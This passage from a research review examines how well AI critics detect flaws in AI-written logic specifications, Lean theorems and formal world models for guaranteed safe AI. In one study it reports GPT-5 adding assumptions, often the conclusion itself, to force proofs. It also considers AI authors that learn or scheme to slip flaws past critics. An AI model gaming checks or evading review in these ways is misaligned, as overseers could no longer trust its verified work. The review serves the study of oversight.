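Vaccarino and colleagues then had each model review its own work. If a specification didn't run, the model received the solver's error message. If it ran, the model compared it with the original problem, wrote a review, and used the review to revise the specification. The review prompt asked the model to either list concrete modelling issues or report that there were none.

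In the logic runs, reviews by the two Claude models flagged 100% of the wrong specifications and 90.6% of the correct ones. About 22% of the 5,020 specifications were wrong, and these rates imply that about 23% of the flagged ones were, so a flag was almost no evidence that a specification was wrong.

Most of the needless rewrites did no visible harm, but across the four models, self-review broke 11.8% of the initially correct specifications (1,006 of 8,559), more than it repaired. The count seems to cover only logic and planning, because the constraint runs didn't record whether the first version was correct.

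The table shows accuracy for the two Claude models. FOLIO and ProverQA are sets of logic problems, Planetarium tests planning, and CP-Bench tests constraints. The last column is for DRAGO, an alternative that Vaccarino and colleagues developed.

| Model and test | First version | After self-review | After DRAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, FOLIO | 75.0% | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, FOLIO | 85.0% | 81.2% | 90.1% |
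| Haiku 4.5, ProverQA | 77.1% | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, ProverQA | 77.2% | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Haiku 4.5, Planetarium | 58.0% | 58.7% | 60.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Planetarium | 79.7% | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| Haiku 4.5, CP-Bench | 35.6% | 55.9% | 62.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, CP-Bench | 61.6% | 69.8% | 79.7% |

Sonnet lost the most on planning. Over three runs, self-review broke 90 of its correct specifications and repaired 6 wrong ones. It had started with 239 of the 242 answerable problems right, so a review could break far more specifications than it could fix, as with self-correction on ordinary reasoning questions.

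Self-review did improve accuracy on constraint problems, but much of the gain came from fixing the many first attempts that had failed to run, rather than from finding silent errors. Averaged over all four models and both sets of constraint problems, accuracy rose from about 32% to 45% after self-review. It rose to 42% when the models fixed only the specifications that the solver had rejected, so reviewing the ones that ran added around 3 points.

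All four models are older or weaker than the best available in late 2026. When Farrag repeated the code-review study, newer models rejected far fewer correct programs than older ones, and the same may well be true for specifications. The 90.6% figure comes from only two models and one review prompt.

### Fixed checks and a rule for keeping changes

In DRAGO a language model still writes the repairs, but ordinary software looks for the problems and decides whether to keep each repair. The software makes three kinds of check:

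- It checks the specification against its own declarations, for example whether every name has been declared and has the right type.
- It runs extra solver queries to find out why something went wrong.
- It compares a few features of the text with the specification using fixed rules, such as whether the text mentions five blocks and the specification declares four.

DRAGO's solver queries helped the model find an error in its specification of a puzzle in which a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The specification required eight crossings, which would bring the boat back to the starting shore, but it also required the boat to finish on the far shore. The solver reported only that no solution existed. DRAGO removed one group of conditions at a time and found that the puzzle became solvable only without the rule that the boat alternates between shores. The model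 then changed the eight crossings to eight positions with seven crossings between them.

DRAGO keeps a repair only if the new version runs and the weighted count of detected problems goes down. Extra rules stop a model from making problems disappear by weakening the specification. For instance, a planning repair can't reduce the number of goals, and if a logic repair changes the answer from "uncertain" to "true" or "false", a new translation of the same problem must usually give the same answer.

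With these rules, only 1.3% of correct specifications broke (110 of 8,528). Averaged over all the tests, accuracy was 12.9 points higher than for the first versions and 8.7 points higher than after self-review.

The checks raise many false alarms. In the logic runs, they flagged 95.3% of the wrong specifications and 42.6% of the correct ones. By the same calculation as before, about 38% of flagged specifications were wrong. One reason may be that DRAGO treats an undetermined conclusion as a problem to fix, although "uncertain" was the right answer to about 35% of the questions. The low breakage rate depends on the rule for keeping repairs, which blocked 94.6% of the rewrites that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

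The checks and the rule work much better together than either does alone. For Haiku on ProverQA, the checks without the rule gave 77.0% accuracy, no better than the first versions, while the two together gave 89.4%. The rule can reject bad repairs, but it can't produce good ones from a vague or mistaken diagnosis. Adding it to ordinary self-review raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average.

Translating each problem several times and choosing among the results wouldn't have achieved this either. Sonnet's three translations led to different answers on only 7 of the 500 ProverQA problems, so when one translation led to a wrong answer, the other two nearly always led to the same wrong answer.

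DRAGO's main weakness is with missing conditions. One FOLIO problem lists six types of wild turkey and states that Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five. The conclusion is that Tom belongs to the sixth type, the ocellated turkey. The model's specification stated that each of the six types is a wild turkey, but not that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six. Tom could therefore be some unlisted seventh type, so the solver found the conclusion undetermined. The solver returns the same result when the original text does leave the question open, and DRAGO answered "uncertain".

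DRAGO would probably not catch the missing rule about the chemicals in the van either, since the solver finds a solution and all the names and units are correct. Vaccarino and colleagues scored logic and constraint specifications by the answers they produced, so some that counted as correct may also lack a condition that didn't affect the answer.

### Judging whether a theorem says what it should

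Lean can check a proof, but not whether the theorem says what somebody intended. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, to judge this for 1,527 Lean statements already labeled faithful or unfaithful.

The model was right 84.5% of the time. It caught 87.2% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly rejected about 20% of the faithful ones, a rate inferred from the published figures. This is a much better balance than the Claude models achieved when reviewing their own logic specifications, but the tasks differ too much to say why. In this task, the critic usually judged another system's work and only had to give a verdict.

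Most of the statements came from textbook exercises, and on those 90.5% of the model's 799 flags were right. On a set that Che and colleagues call graduate-level, only 40 of 78 flags were right (51.3%). The model rejected many faithful statements in this set, so the drop isn't only due to there being fewer unfaithful ones to find. Of the 143 statements on which it gave a usable verdict, at least 40 were unfaithful, so at most 103 were faithful. It rejected 38 of those, a false-alarm rate of at least 37%.

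These statements were probably harder to judge because of how they were chosen. They come from audits in which Zhang and colleagues had people review every translation by their agent that compiled but that GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had rejected. At least one of those models had therefore already misjudged each faithful statement in the group. Calling the statements "graduate-level" may also be generous, since three of the four source textbooks were written for undergraduates.

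### What Lean could add

Che and colleagues also collected evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. For each statement, their tool searches for a counterexample, checks whether the assumptions contradict each other, and tries removing each assumption in turn.

For example, the statement that n − m + m = n for natural numbers assumes that m is no larger than n. This assumption is needed, though it looks unnecessary, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. When the tool removes the assumption, it finds that 0 − 1 + 1 gives 1 instead of 0. In other cases the proof still works without an assumption, which suggests that the assumption doesn't belong in the statement.

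When only counterexamples and contradictory assumptions counted as flaws, the tool flagged 47 statements, and 45 of those flags matched the label. But it caught only about 5% of the unfaithful statements. When unnecessary assumptions also counted, it caught 8%, and 75 of its 85 flags were correct. The unfaithful statements it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which could be detected only by checking the informal text.

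This evidence did little to improve the model's verdicts, because the model had already rejected most of the statements that the tool flagged. With the evidence added to the prompt, accuracy was 84.0%, about the same as without it. Letting the evidence overrule the model changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better according to the labels. The other two were on statements that are false when n = 0. The benchmark's own reference version excludes that case, so those two labels may be wrong.

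Machine checks were more useful for detecting when a correct verdict may have gone out of date. For example, a reviewer might approve a theorem about a function that moves a number into a given range, and someone might later change how the function handles an empty range. The theorem's text is the same and its proof may still pass, but the theorem now means something slightly different. ProofPatch records which definitions each verdict relied on and flags the verdict for a new review if any of them changes.

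Che and colleagues tested this on 229 real revisions to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, treating every theorem as already reviewed. Of the 12,898 verdicts, 118 needed another review. In 78 of those cases, the theorem's text hadn't changed, so a tool that compared only the text would have missed them.

### Old judges and new authors

Zhang and colleagues passed a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. This test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of the 59 translations by a separate system, Aristotle. The reviewers agreed with 44 of the 46 passes, but with only 4 of the 7 failures among translations that compiled. For translations by the GPT-5.2 agent, they agreed with 54 of 67 such failures.

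The results changed when the models writing the translations were better than the judge. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released after GPT-5.2, translated the same 227 statements, and GPT-5.2 was the only judge. It accepted each model's translations of 83% of the statements and rejected 54 translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed those 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by GPT-5.2 and 11 to faults in the original statements, and 7 could have been either.

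That count is uncertain because Opus was reviewing some of its own translations, and in a comparison with human labels this two-model review missed about one real error in six. But some of the evidence doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. In nine cases GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, and Lean proved that the two were equivalent. Two of the translations were identical word for word, yet GPT-5.2 gave one a score of 10 and the other a score of 2.

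Much of this probably happens, as before, because flaws are rare. Models that translate better make fewer real errors, but GPT-5.2's false alarms didn't become rarer. It rejected an estimated 8% of its own agent's faithful translations, and at least 11% of those by each newer model.

Many of its objections were to unusual but equivalent ways of writing something. Others were plain mistakes, such as the claim, disproved in Lean, that a permutation was the inverse of the one the exercise asked for. Giving GPT-5.2 the relevant library definitions didn't help. Of 16 translations that people considered faithful but one or both of the original judges had rejected, GPT-5.2 accepted the same 8 with and without the definitions.

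People find these judgements hard too. One exercise says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions in the agent's Lean translation but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

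When people reviewed translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, any two reviewers agreed on about 70–75% of them. Checks in Lean also showed that a majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations in the audits. The human labels used to score these critics are therefore a rough guide on hard cases.

### Errors that a judge overlooks

A model that has to prove something may distort the formalization to make the proof work. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. The models had to invent all the formal vocabulary for each problem, with no library to restrict them, so there was no standard formalization to compare theirs with.

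When the models wrote the formalization and the proof together, they showed little sign of systematic cheating. They usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof, even with a prompt hinting that a literal translation might not be enough.

In another set-up, the models wrote the formalization first and then had to prove the result without changing it. GPT-5 added assumptions anyway in 107 cases. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these and found that GPT-5 had assumed the conclusion in 59. The added assumptions were easy to detect because software could compare the formalization before and after the proof attempt.

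DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formalization at that stage, and its errors were already there. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires a rule that connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as though it already mentioned the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. Comparing versions of the formalization would not have revealed the error, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, missed it.

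It also missed a case in which "a design by Max" had become a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues manually checked 50 of its verdicts and found six missed errors, as well as false alarms about formulas that were logically equivalent to the original, even though the prompt listed common equivalences to prevent them. We can't calculate a miss rate from this check, because the paper doesn't give how many of the 50 contained errors, and the sample came from cases that already looked suspicious.

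Kim and colleagues point out that guaranteed safe AI has the same gap if a model writes the formal description.

In one test that needs no judge, Kim and colleagues asked each model to prove a conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. If both proofs succeed, either the model translated the problem differently each time or the problem itself is flawed. On FOLIO, the cause was mostly flawed problems, and they traced errors to eight of them, seven with contradictory premises and one with the wrong answer in the key.

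### Silent errors in the benchmark

Vaccarino and colleagues found a much larger fault in Planetarium. Its "floor-tile" problems describe robots that paint tiles on a grid, and both Claude models did unexpectedly badly on them. On 58 of 100 sampled problems, every model failed in every run with every repair method.

The cause was the software that had turned the formal reference specifications into English. It had written "The robot is at tile robot1", with the robot's name in place of the tile's, so the question left out the robot's starting tile. It had also reversed the directions between tiles, so a tile to the right of another in the reference was to its left in the question. A model that translated the question faithfully would get the wrong grid.

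These two faults affect exactly half (3,086) of the 6,172 floor-tile test problems. Nobody seems to have noticed earlier, because software both wrote the questions and scored the answers. After Vaccarino and colleagues corrected the wording of the 58 sampled problems, Haiku solved 52 on the first attempt and Sonnet solved 49.

The faults don't inflate the 11.8% breakage rate, because a specification marked wrong before self-review can't be counted as one that self-review broke. But they would distort a test of critics, as bad labels did in the code studies, because a critic that rightly approved a translation would be scored as having missed a flaw.

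## How far do these results carry over to formal world models?

The results carry over best to flaws inside a world model, such as a contradiction or a rule that breaks a stated requirement. They are much less informative about whether the model describes the world correctly, because critics had to judge that in hardly any of the tests. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how many flaws AI critics find in AI-written world models. Any prediction therefore has to start from results on code, proofs and specifications, and allow for how world models differ from these.

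### Flaws inside the model and flaws of fit

In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude to UPPAAL, a model checker. Model checkers explore the states a model can reach and report whether a given property holds. In one session, a user asked Claude to model a stormwater pond and find a way to operate its outlet that would keep the water between 1.0 and 2.5 metres deep.

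A critic needs only the model and the user's request to find many of the mistakes Claude could have made here. For example, Claude could have confused millimetres of rain with metres of water, written two rules that contradict each other, or put the overflow at 3 metres when the user had said 2.5. Software can find some of these mistakes without a critic.

No solver could have detected that the model's rain was unrealistic for Denmark, where the researchers work, because nothing in the model is inconsistent. Somebody has to compare the rain with weather records. Claude made up scenarios with 34 to 108 mm of rain a day, although Denmark gets about 2 mm, and did point out that its figures were a stress test. UPPAAL then estimated that the pond would overflow in about 5% of simulated days. That estimate can be correct for the model's rain and still be of little use to the owner of a Danish pond.

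Choices like this can decide whether a system counts as safe. In another session, Claude modelled a network whose devices must deliver messages on time even if their clocks are slightly off. When each device had its own constant clock error, the schedule tolerated errors of up to two time units. When every event had an independent timing error, UPPAAL reported missed deadlines even in the case meant to represent perfect clocks. Both results were correct for their models, but somebody who knows the hardware has to decide which model describes the real clocks.

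Farrag, Kong and colleagues, and Vaccarino and colleagues, measured how well critics find internal flaws and mismatches with a text. None of their critics had to know how much it rains in Denmark. A language model may well know this, but their results don't show how often it would notice a wrong figure. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that even a perfect model of physical laws wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

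### What the critic can compare the model with

Some descriptions make clear what belongs in the model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, language models turned short descriptions into formal games, which list who can act, what they can do and what may happen next. One description explicitly ruled out inventing bid amounts, but Claude Opus 5 added extra bid levels, which expanded a compact game to 101 states. A critic should be able to catch this kind of error much as it would catch a bug in a short program.

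Other descriptions leave more open to interpretation. In one, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host wants men and women to sit together, but a staff member privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate them. Qwen's model of this description had five possible endings, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had two. Both might be reasonable, and a critic that rejects one may only be interpreting the description differently.

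Vague requirements should therefore lead to more false alarms. This already happens with short exercises. Farrag examined 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected, and in 29 of them an ambiguous requirement caused the dispute. Vague requirements should also lead to more missed flaws, since a critic can't report a violation of a requirement that nobody wrote down.

### What running the model can settle

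Being able to run a world model should make criticism more reliable, because many claims about a model concern what follows from it, and a model checker can often settle those. The model checker UPPAAL corrected Claude in two of the sessions that Dolog and colleagues describe. In one, Claude expected that removing a time limit from a protocol would let two processes use a shared resource at once. UPPAAL showed that they still couldn't, but that they could now get stuck. In the network session, Claude predicted a 1 in 64 chance of a missed deadline under one set of conditions, but it had overlooked a second way to fail, and the right answer was 2 in 64.

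A model checker can also show whether a requirement is too weak to be useful. If a requirement still holds however badly someone breaks the model, it probably isn't testing anything. In a model of a conveyor belt that sorts coloured boxes, Claude deliberately included too few timers and confirmed that UPPAAL then reported a violation.

Showing a critic some results helps much less. When Farrag gave the code critics each program's output on the examples in its requirement, the false-alarm rate fell by 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels. After Farrag settled the disputed labels, the drop was only 0.4 points, which could be chance. Such examples probably add little because they cover the cases the program's author was most likely to get right.

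### Missing parts

The type of error in AI-written world models seems to depend on the setting. For games with fixed rules, the five models in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* mostly added things that didn't belong. For open-ended situations, four of the five mostly left things out. On average, 77–86% of the features these four included were in the reference, but they covered only 21–38% of the reference. The fifth, Claude Opus 5, covered 72% of the reference, but only 45% of the features it included were in it. The researchers derived the references from their own criteria, and other people might have expected different features.

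Omissions should raise the miss rate. They made up most of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed in advanced proofs, and DRAGO's checks had trouble catching them too. Omissions are also hard to find by checking a world model line by line, because there is no faulty line to flag. The critic has to start from the situation being modeled and work out what the model should contain.

A missing requirement can also make a bad system look safe. When the pond's outlet opened and closed at random, the pond was nearly empty, with an average depth of 0.22 metres, so it overflowed about as rarely as it did under the controller Claude had set up. Both ways of running the pond would have met a specification that covered only overflow.

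Simple checklists don't solve this. In the study of AI-written games, all 135 models passed an automatic check for expected content, even though most differed from the reference. The researchers have also designed a more direct test, in which people mark each feature of a situation as necessary, plausible or forbidden, and a language model then looks for omissions and unsupported additions. Comparing the language model's findings with people's marks would measure the critic's precision and recall on world models, but the researchers haven't run this test yet.

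### Large models and authors who adapt to the critic

Critics miss far more bugs in real codebases than in short programs. A model of a power grid would be much more like a codebase than a short program, so its size alone should make critics miss a larger share of its flaws. Size can also make verification too slow to finish. With five black boxes on the conveyor belt, verification timed out until Claude rewrote the model to treat the boxes as interchangeable.

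Almost all the measured rates come from work whose author wasn't trying to get flaws past the critic. An AI that writes world models might get flaws past a critic deliberately, or might learn to because its training rewards world models that critics accept. Kong and colleagues' test comes closest to this case, because they kept only proofs that a verifier model found hard to judge, but nobody had designed the flaws in those proofs to get past the verifier.

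Even an honest author can make a critic less effective by fixing everything it reports. Consider again a critic that catches half of all flaws 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. After the author fixes what the first review found, about 89% of the remaining flaws are of the harder-to-catch type. A second review, if independent of the first, catches only 28% of the remaining flaws. An author trained against the same critic for thousands of rounds could end up producing almost only flaws that the critic misses.

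### A thousand clauses

The measured rates lead to very different workloads. Suppose a world model has 1,000 clauses that someone can check separately, such as "the controller adjusts the outlet every 30 minutes". The table shows what the critic would report if 10 of the clauses were flawed, and if 100 were. It assumes that the measured rates apply to each clause, that the critic judges each clause independently, and that each flagged clause counts as one report.

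| Source of the rates | Real flaws reported (10 flawed) | False reports (10 flawed) | Real flaws reported (100 flawed) | False reports (100 flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs: 99% detected, 5.9% false alarms | 10 | 58 | 99 | 53 |
| Advanced proofs: 55% detected, 21% false alarms | 5 or 6 | 209 | 55 | 190 |
| Self-review of logic specifications: 100% detected, 90.6% false alarms | 10 | 897 | 100 | 815 |

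The rates for programs come from Farrag, after the disputed labels were settled. The rates for proofs are for GPT-5.5 and count a detection only to the extent that GPT-5.5's reason matched the experts' notes. GPT-5.5 would also flag about two more of the 10 flawed clauses, but for a wrong or incomplete reason.

With 10 flawed clauses, 15% of the critic's reports are right at the code rates, 3% at the proof rates and 1% at the self-review rates. With 100 flawed clauses, these shares rise to 65%, 22% and 11%. If a person needs ten minutes to check each report, checking them all in the 10-flaw case takes about 11 hours at the code rates, 36 at the proof rates and 151 at the self-review rates. Reading all the clauses without a critic would probably take less than 151 hours.

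A safety proof may need every flaw to be gone, which is a much harder test. At the code rates, the critic has a 92% chance of catching all 10 flaws but only a 45% chance of catching all 100. At the proof rates, its chance of catching all 10 for the right reason is about 0.3%. So when a model starts out with more flaws, the critic's reports look better, but the model is less trustworthy after review.

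Two results give a rough idea of which column of the table is more realistic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8–34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language had the right meaning. If each translation had 20 clauses and the errors were independent, about 6% of the clauses would be flawed. In the logic runs by Vaccarino and colleagues, about 78% of the specifications were right, so the same calculation gives a flaw rate of about 1% of clauses. The figure of 20 clauses is an assumption, but both estimated flaw rates fall roughly within the table's range.

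The most important assumption is that the rates apply to single clauses. Vaccarino and colleagues measured them on whole specifications, and a longer text gives a critic more chances to object. If their specifications had ten clauses each, a false-alarm rate of 21% per clause would be enough for the critic to flag 90.6% of the correct ones. The bottom row would then have about 208 false reports instead of 897. The proof rates are also for whole proofs, so the figure of 209 may be too high.

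The critic's reports are also unlikely to be independent. If the critic misunderstands one definition, it may object to all fifty clauses that use it, and a person could dismiss those objections together. It may also approve fifty clauses that rest on the same mistake. The table does not cover missing clauses, which may be the most common flaw in open-ended settings.

### What supporters and critics have argued

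Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have mostly proposed using AI review to help human experts. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the safety specification has to hold in every possible world. A machine-written model can reach level 3 if human domain experts audit it fully. Without that audit, a machine-learned model that gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature is at level 2. By this definition, a model audited by AI critics instead of human experts would stay below level 3, however good the critics were.

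Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, defends a similar division of labour in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. AI assistants would suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences that reveal gaps or contradictions, but people would stay in charge. Ammann opposes fully automating the modelling because a mistaken or scheming AI could then introduce errors that nobody catches.

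Plans have since moved towards more automation. ARIA originally described using frontier AI to help domain experts build mathematical models. Its revised plan is for tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work at "unprecedented speed and scale". People could still review the most important assumptions, but they couldn't read everything the agents wrote.

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes, argues that a proof about a simplified model isn't a guarantee about the world. He also expects AI to help more with proving things than with modelling and specification, where many of the hardest problems lie. The study of AI-written games fits this fairly well, since most of the errors in that study were silent.

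Ammann answers that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that only puts a limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature itself. Such models are called over-approximations because they allow for everything that could happen and usually for some things that couldn't. Ammann would also monitor the running system and switch to a safer controller if the data stopped matching the model.

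This would mean the critic only has to check whether a clause leaves out anything that could happen, not whether the clause is exactly right. That is easier in some cases, but it requires finding omissions, which critics seem to be bad at. A clause can also be so broad that it permits nearly everything, which makes it useless.

A reader who took part in the workshop behind the original proposal replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations were feasible. They called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader objected that this criticism was unfair less than a year after the proposal came out. A third asked what an over-approximation of human psychology would look like. Ammann concedes in the post that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for systems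 such as power grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a capable AI might plan well using knowledge it can't write down in a form that people or critics could check.

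### Reasons for hope and for doubt

Newer models and better training have improved critics so quickly that any of these predictions may soon be too pessimistic. At the rates Mahmud measured for Claude Haiku 5.5 on hardware designs, the critic in the 1,000-clause example would report about 10 real flaws and fewer than 20 false alarms.

Tools could help more with world models than with proofs in ordinary language, because a world model is already in a form that software can run. Dolog and colleagues had repeatedly failed to fix a model of cars changing lanes. Using UPPAAL, Claude found two bugs in it in a single session. The researchers ran each case only once, so they describe such successes as their own judgements.

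The main reason to doubt that these results carry over is that all this progress relied on knowing the right answer. Farrag could run programs on new inputs, and Kong and colleagues had experts check about 2,000 proofs. For a world model, the equivalent would be experts who agree on what the model should contain, or enough observations to show where it goes wrong. Both are hard to get for rare disasters, which the safety proof is often meant to rule out.

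Errors that the author and the critic share are also harder to detect without such an answer. In the study of AI-written games, all five models scored badly on the same two games, but the researchers think this may be because those games can reasonably be described in several ways, rather than because the models shared a mistake.

Each view may hold for different parts of a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using detailed, rigorous models for engineered parts such as sensors, and looser ones for social behaviour. A sensor model has a written specification, and engineers can test it against the device, so the results for code are a reasonable guide to how well a critic would check it. A model of how people will react may have no specification and little data, so the code results are probably far too optimistic for it.
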